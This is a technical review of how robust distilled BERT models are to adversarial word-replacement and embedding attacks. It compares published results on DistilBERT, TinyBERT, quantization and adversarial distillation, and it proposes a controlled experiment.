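|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (teacher) | 12 | 110 million | 768 | |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 million | 768 | Predictions of hidden words, and internal vectors |
| TinyBERT, six-layer version | 6 | 67 million | 768 | Embeddings, attention and internal vectors, layer by layer |
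| MiniLM, six-layer version | 6 | 66 million | 768 | Attention in the last layer |

A developer can then fine-tune any of them on labelled examples, as with BERT. A DistilBERT sentiment classifier has therefore usually not been trained on a teacher's soft labels for sentiment, so an argument about the effect of training on soft labels for a task may not apply to it.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation was also once proposed as a defence against attacks. In defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, the student is the same size as the teacher. Both train at a high temperature, and the student then runs at a temperature of 1.

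Suppose the student learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.96 at $\tau = 20$. Its logits divided by 20 then differ by $\ln 24 \approx 3.178$, so the logits differ by about 63.6. At a temperature of 1, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin's gradient times about $2.5 \times 10^{-28}$, which can easily round to zero. An attack that follows this gradient gets stuck, which is called gradient masking.

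The vulnerability remains, because dividing all the logits by 20 would restore a usable gradient without changing any predicted label. An attack can also avoid the unusable gradient by lowering the margin directly. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation at first seemed to reduce sensitivity to gradient attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that it didn't stop.

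*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested defensive distillation on two text classification datasets and concluded that it did not make the networks more robust on either.

DistilBERT's developers wanted a smaller model, and nobody proposed it as a defence against attacks. The failure of defensive distillation therefore doesn't show that DistilBERT is fragile.

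### Why a student might be weaker or stronger

A smaller model has less capacity, so it may fit the training data with a cruder rule that is easier to attack. If low capacity makes distilled models vulnerable, undistilled models of the same size should be equally vulnerable, and robustness should fall as models shrink.

Distillation might also lose useful features. A teacher may use several kinds of evidence for a label, some of which rarely change its output on the training texts. A student can match those outputs well without learning to use the evidence that rarely changes them. If this happens, the distilled model should be less robust than an undistilled one of the same size, especially on texts where the most common cue is misleading.

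Soft labels penalize extreme confidence and may make the student's outputs smoother. Smoother outputs alone aren't enough to make the student more robust, because the minimum adversarial radius for a linear margin is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. If soft labels halve both, the radius stays the same. If soft labels do improve robustness, a student that learned the task from them should have a larger radius than the same network trained on ordinary labels.

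A student with fewer layers has fewer places where a small perturbation can grow. If this makes the student more robust, any six-layer model should resist embedding perturbations better than BERT, whether or not it is distilled.

### TextFooler against BERT's students

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a different group from the *Elephant in the Room* team, compared several ways of compressing the same BERT teacher. They attacked each model with TextFooler on MNLI and averaged the results over three runs. They also measured label loyalty, the share of examples on which a compressed model predicts the same label as its teacher.

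| Model | Layers | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Queries per attack | Label loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 12 | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 | 100% |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4% | 5.9% | 80.8 | 88.9% |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7% | 6.7% | 82.1 | 88.9% |
| BERT-PKD | 6 | 81.3% | 6.4% | 81.9 | 88.9% |
| Lower half of BERT, ordinary labels | 6 | 81.1% | 4.4% | 78.0 | 87.7% |
| Lower half of BERT, soft labels only | 6 | 81.1% | 6.2% | 80.1 | 89.2% |
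| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8% | 8.3% | 89.7 | 88.1% |

BERT-PKD learns the task from a fine-tuned teacher. BERT-of-Theseus gradually replaces the teacher's layers with a smaller number of new ones during training, without using a distillation loss.

DistilBERT was slightly less robust than BERT to TextFooler, which succeeded against about 93% of the examples DistilBERT originally classified correctly, compared with 90% for BERT. These rates are approximate because the original accuracies come from a public test server with hidden labels, so the attack probably used different examples.

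The two models made from the lower half of BERT are the best test of soft labels because they start from the same weights and differ mainly in their training labels. Accuracy under attack was 4.4% without soft labels and 6.2% with them, so soft labels seem to help a little.

The result for BERT-of-Theseus is evidence against the capacity explanation. The model has six layers, half as many as its teacher, and was just as robust to TextFooler, so halving the number of layers doesn't have to reduce robustness. The other six-layer models were all less robust than the teacher, so having fewer layers doesn't seem to improve robustness either, and the training method made more difference than the size.

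Agreement with the teacher on ordinary text was a poor guide to robustness. Xu and colleagues also defined probability loyalty, which compares the two models' probabilities $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M$:

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)}.$$

BERT-of-Theseus scored 82.5% on this measure and DistilBERT 88.4%, yet BERT-of-Theseus was the more robust of the two.

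All of these models did badly, which makes the ranking less informative. When an attack succeeds about nine times in ten, the texts that withstand it are unusual, and a stricter limit on word changes might produce a different order. On SST-2, Xu and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy under attack, which was 7.5% for BERT and 7.2% for a six-layer student.

### Three more attacks on DistilBERT

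Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, attacked BERT and DistilBERT on SST-2 and on Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with emotions such as sadness and fear. They used the word-replacement attacks TextFooler, PSO and PWWS. The table gives accuracy under attack. The last two columns are for versions of the models that store their numbers in 8 bits instead of 32.

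| Data | Attack | BERT | DistilBERT | BERT, 8-bit | DistilBERT, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.99% | 3.69% | 27.00% | 26.95% |
| | PSO | 6.96% | 6.96% | 16.04% | 16.54% |
| | PWWS | 12.00% | 14.20% | 55.70% | 45.50% |
| Emotion | TextFooler | 2.00% | 1.51% | 19.90% | 15.71% |
| | PSO | 7.78% | 5.66% | 13.53% | 9.74% |
| | PWWS | 6.90% | 5.40% | 29.30% | 27.30% |

At full precision, DistilBERT did worse than BERT in four of the six comparisons, equally well in one and better in one. The paper reports a sample size of 1,000 texts, although percentages such as 5.99% can't come from a sample of exactly that size. With about 1,000 texts, the standard error of most of these differences is 1 to 1.5 points, and the largest difference is 2.3 points.

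BERT was also more accurate than DistilBERT on SST-2 before the attacks (94.1% compared with 89.7%). TextFooler had a higher success rate against DistilBERT than against BERT (96% compared with 94%), but PWWS had a lower one (84% compared with 87%). Neshaei and colleagues downloaded models that were already fine-tuned, so some of these differences may come from the fine-tuning rather than distillation.

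*Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) compared five models on Rotten Tomatoes. BERT-Attack made both BERT and DistilBERT misclassify 100% of the texts by changing about three words in each. An attack that adds typing errors made both models misclassify 50%, and one limited to a fixed list of replacements made BERT misclassify 40% and DistilBERT 30%.

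Against the other three models, BERT-Attack reached 80% on RoBERTa, 90% on ALBERT (a smaller BERT whose layers share weights) and 100% on XLNet. Every rate in the comparison is a multiple of 10, which suggests that Vitorino and colleagues attacked very few texts. If they attacked ten, the difference between 40% and 30% is one text, and the experiment is too small to rank the models.

### The smallest model lost the most

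In *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*, Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) used BERT-Attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews, limiting the attack to three important words per review. The replacement words came from BERT-base for every target.

| Target | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 340 million | 94.4% | 56.4% | 40% |
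| BERT-base | 12 | 110 million | 91.3% | 22.0% | 76% |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 million | 92.2% | 34.4% | 63% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 41.7 million | 90.7% | 31.4% | 65% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 11.3 million | 88.9% | 24.6% | 72% |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 4.4 million | 85.1% | 11.0% | 87% |

The last model, called "Tiny BERT" in the paper, has two layers and 128-dimensional embeddings, like the BERT-tiny used in work on certification. It is not the six-layer TinyBERT that Xu and colleagues tested.

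Rai and colleagues conclude that compressed models are more vulnerable than the large model. If BERT-base is excluded, the success rate rises steadily as the models get smaller, which fits the capacity explanation. But BERT-base is much more vulnerable than DistilBERT, its student, and the 12-point difference is too large to be sampling error with 1,000 reviews.

This exception may be due to the attack, which used words suggested by BERT-base. Those words may work especially well against a fine-tuned copy of BERT-base, because the two models have nearly the same weights. Ordinary variation between fine-tuning runs could also be the cause, since the table gives only one result per model. Repeating the attack with words suggested by a different model could help distinguish between these explanations.

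The comparison is also weaker evidence about distillation than it seems. Rai and colleagues count BERT-base as a compressed version of BERT-large, but Google trained the two separately. Google also pretrained the medium, mini and tiny models in the ordinary way and intended distillation to be used during fine-tuning. The trend across these models may therefore be due to size alone.

### Students compared with undistilled models of the same size

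*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) includes the controls that most of these experiments lack. It compares DistilBERT and MiniLM with two undistilled six-layer models, one made from the first six layers of BERT and the other pretrained from scratch. It also tests pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero but keeps all twelve layers.

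The models were tested on datasets where a shortcut that works in the training data fails, rather than with attacks. In MNLI, for example, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise usually follows from it. HANS contains 30,000 artificial pairs on which this rule is unreliable. For instance, "The lawyer near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced".

For each model, Du and colleagues calculated the share of its ordinary accuracy that it loses on the harder test set, then divided this by BERT's share. A ratio above 1 means the smaller model loses a larger share than BERT does. The last column averages the ratio over three tasks.

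| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 66 million | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.130 |
| Pruned by 40% | 65.4 million | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.101 |
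| Pruned by 70% | 32.7 million | 81.8% | 52.2% | 1.127 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.6 points on HANS, where its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who tested only on MNLI would have missed the larger drop.

Du and colleagues argue that distillation itself contributes to this weakness, because the distilled models have higher ratios than the undistilled ones. The evidence for this is thin, since DistilBERT's ratio of 1.159 is almost the same as the 1.155 of a model made by removing half of BERT's layers. The model pretrained from scratch did somewhat better, but on HANS all four six-layer models scored within one point of each other.

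Results for the pruned models suggest that parameter count isn't the whole explanation either. The model pruned by 70% has half as many parameters as DistilBERT but a lower average ratio. Keeping all twelve layers may preserve more of BERT's behaviour than keeping more weights in fewer layers.

The HANS results support the idea that small models lose useful features, but they don't measure vulnerability to small perturbations. HANS uses fixed sentences to test for a known shortcut, relying on word overlap, while an attack searches for a change that fools a particular model. A model could stop relying on word overlap and still be fooled by a very small perturbation.

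### Does lower precision make a model robust?

In the results from Neshaei and colleagues, storing the models in 8 bits (quantization) raised accuracy under attack by an average of 18.7 points. This looks like a large gain in robustness with almost no drawback, for both DistilBERT and BERT.

The testing method can explain much of the quantized model's apparent robustness. The paper describes generating adversarial texts and giving the same ones to both the original and the quantized model. If the attack ran only against the original, the quantized model was never tested against an attack designed for it. Attacks like TextFooler normally stop once they have changed the label, so their texts tend to lie just past the decision boundary. A small rounding error from quantization can be enough to restore the correct label.

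Xu and colleagues also found a large gain. On MNLI, an 8-bit version of BERT was 40.2% accurate under TextFooler, compared with 8.1% for the original. They report a separate query count for each model, which suggests that they attacked the quantized version directly and that failed transfer doesn't explain the gain.

Low precision alone doesn't explain the quantized model's 40.2% accuracy under attack either. A model fine-tuned with simulated 8-bit rounding, so that it could adapt to the rounding, reached only 6.8%. Fine-tuning the quantized model again lowered its accuracy under attack to 7.1%. The apparent robustness came from rounding errors the model hadn't adapted to, and those errors also lowered its ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%.

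Xu and colleagues suggest that the rounding acts as regularization, reducing overfitting, but it may instead disrupt the attack. TextFooler ranks words for replacement by how much the model's confidence changes when it removes each one, and rounding errors could make this ranking less reliable. Testing with an attack that tries replacements at every position, without ranking the words, could distinguish the two explanations.

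### Random replacement by similar words

In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much random word replacement BERT and DistilBERT can tolerate. They did this while evaluating a statistical test they developed to check whether a trained model still makes the same predictions after a compiler converts it into faster code.

They kept the length of each text fixed and gave each token a probability $p$ of being replaced by one of the ten tokens with the embeddings nearest to its own. For each text, they looked for the highest $p$ at which they could show that at most 1% of the random variants changed the label. They also ran an attack limited to the same ten replacements for each token.

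On SST-2, which model the attack fooled more often depended on the compiler. With TorchInductor, the attack fooled BERT on all 100 sentences and DistilBERT on 94. With TensorRT, it fooled BERT on 81 and DistilBERT on 92. Neither model had been retrained, so these counts don't show that either is more robust.

For 76% of the sentences that the attack could flip on DistilBERT, the test found a positive rate of random replacement that the model could tolerate. The figure was the same with both compilers. For BERT, it was 82% with TorchInductor and 52% with TensorRT. The test couldn't confirm any positive rate as safe for the remaining sentences.

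Sentences that tolerated more random replacement also tended to require more replacements from the attacker, with a rank correlation between 0.68 and 0.75 for both models. Li and colleagues don't claim that the replacements preserve meaning, so some of the changed labels may be correct.

### The missing gradient experiment

All of this evidence comes from changes to text or from fixed test sets. It doesn't show how far an attacker must move DistilBERT's embeddings to change its predicted label, or how that distance compares with BERT's.

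*Evasion Attacks* tested its DistilBERT spam filter only against edits written in advance, such as "netw0rk cust0mer", and not against PGD, so it doesn't fill this gap. In one case, the edits made the filter detect a spam message it had previously missed.

No published study appears to run PGD on the embeddings of both DistilBERT and its teacher under the same conditions. The experiment would be fairly cheap. It needs at least four models:

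1. BERT-base, fine-tuned on ordinary labels.
2. DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the same labels.
3. The first six layers of BERT, fine-tuned on the same labels.
4. The same six layers, fine-tuned on soft labels from the first model.

The experimenter would fine-tune each model on the same data with the same settings, using at least five random seeds. Without several seeds, a difference between two models could be due to random variation between training runs.

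The perturbation budget has to scale with each model's embeddings, for example with the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues report that in BERT-tiny, half of all tokens are at an L∞ distance of between 0.093 and 0.119 from their nearest neighbour, so the median describes the vocabulary well.

The experimenter must also state the norm. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) trains with ε = 0.01 as the L2 norm of the perturbation to a whole embedding table. For a 20-token text with 768 entries per token, an L∞ budget of 0.01 allows a perturbation whose L2 norm is up to 124 times as large.

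For each sentence, PGD and bisection would give an upper bound on the minimum adversarial radius. Matched random noise would show how much larger a perturbation has to be when its direction is random. If both distances were shorter for DistilBERT than for BERT but their ratio were the same, DistilBERT would be more sensitive in general. If only the adversarial distance were shorter, DistilBERT would be unusually vulnerable in the directions the attack finds.

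The comparison should use sentences that all four models classify correctly, so that differences in ordinary accuracy don't affect it. The radii would then test the explanations given earlier:

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| All six-layer models have smaller radii than BERT | Less capacity |
| All six-layer models have larger radii than BERT | Fewer layers amplify perturbations less |
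| DistilBERT has a smaller radius than the undistilled six-layer model | Distillation loses useful features |
| Soft labels give the six-layer model a larger radius | Smoother outputs |

Running TextFooler on the same models would show whether the ranking by radius matches the ranking by robustness to word replacement.

### Attacks that transfer from teacher to student

An attacker may have access to the teacher but not the student. For example, a company might fine-tune DistilBERT privately, while anyone can download BERT. The attacker can find an adversarial example for BERT and hope that it also fools DistilBERT.

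For embedding perturbations, the linear approximation shows what this depends on. Let $g_T$ and $g_S$ be the gradients of the teacher's and student's margins, and let $\phi$ be the angle between them. An L2 perturbation of length ε that points directly against $g_T$ lowers the student's margin by

$$\epsilon\,\|g_S\|_2\cos\phi.$$

Attacking the student directly would lower it by $\epsilon\|g_S\|_2$, so the transferred attack is $\cos\phi$ times as effective. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker would need ten times the budget for the same effect. The perturbation would still be about 12 times as effective as typical random noise of the same size on a 20-token text.

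This calculation requires both models to use comparable embeddings. DistilBERT starts training from BERT's weights and also uses 768 numbers per token, so its embeddings may still be similar enough. BERT-tiny uses only 128 numbers per token, so a perturbation of BERT's embeddings can't be added to its embeddings.

Adversarial texts don't have this restriction, because any model can take them as input. The quantization results give some idea of how well they transfer, if Neshaei and colleagues generated their texts on the original models. BERT misclassified 88% of the SST-2 texts altered by PWWS, but its 8-bit copy misclassified 44%. For TextFooler, the figures were 94% and 73%.

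The quantized copy agrees closely with the original on ordinary text, and their accuracies are within a point of each other. A distilled student differs more from its teacher. Xu and colleagues found that DistilBERT and its BERT teacher labeled 11% of MNLI examples differently. Attacks on BERT would therefore probably transfer less well to DistilBERT than to a quantized BERT. An attacker could compensate by changing more words after the teacher's label flips, until the teacher's margin is strongly negative.

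### Training a student to be robust

If the teacher is robust, distillation may be able to pass some of that robustness on. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes adversarial distillation, which adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L_{\text{soft}}(f_S(x'), f_T(x')).$$

The attack searches the allowed region $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the input $x'$ on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, and training then reduces that difference. This makes sense only if the teacher classifies $x'$ correctly, because a student trained to match a fragile teacher would learn the teacher's adversarial errors.

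In another version, which avoids this problem, the student receives an adversarially perturbed input, and the KL term trains it to match the teacher's output on the original input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces this approach to Goldblum and colleagues.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* summarizes later research as showing that adversarial training creates robustness and distillation transfers it efficiently. An ordinary BERT, trained without adversarial examples, has no such robustness to transfer, which is consistent with DistilBERT's low accuracy under word-replacement attacks.

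Distilling from a robust teacher does not always produce a robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trained a small image classifier with many robust teachers and six distillation methods, then tested each student with AutoAttack. Adversarial training without a teacher reached 46.46% accuracy. Averaged across the six methods, accuracy was more than 3 points higher than this with some teachers and more than 3 points lower with others. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also examines why robust teachers fail.

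Du and colleagues tried a different remedy for text, aimed at shortcuts rather than attacks. They pruned BERT to five levels and measured how much each example's loss varied across them. They counted examples whose loss varied little as easy, which agreed with an existing division into easy and hard examples 82.8% of the time. They then used the estimated difficulty to smooth the distillation targets, and report better accuracy on the harder test sets with no drop on ordinary ones.

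Adversarial distillation could also work on a text classifier's embeddings. The version that compares the student's output on perturbed embeddings with the teacher's output on the original text is the easier one to apply, because the two models don't need embeddings of the same size. It also takes less compute, because the teacher processes each text once and only the smaller student computes gradients at every step of the attack.
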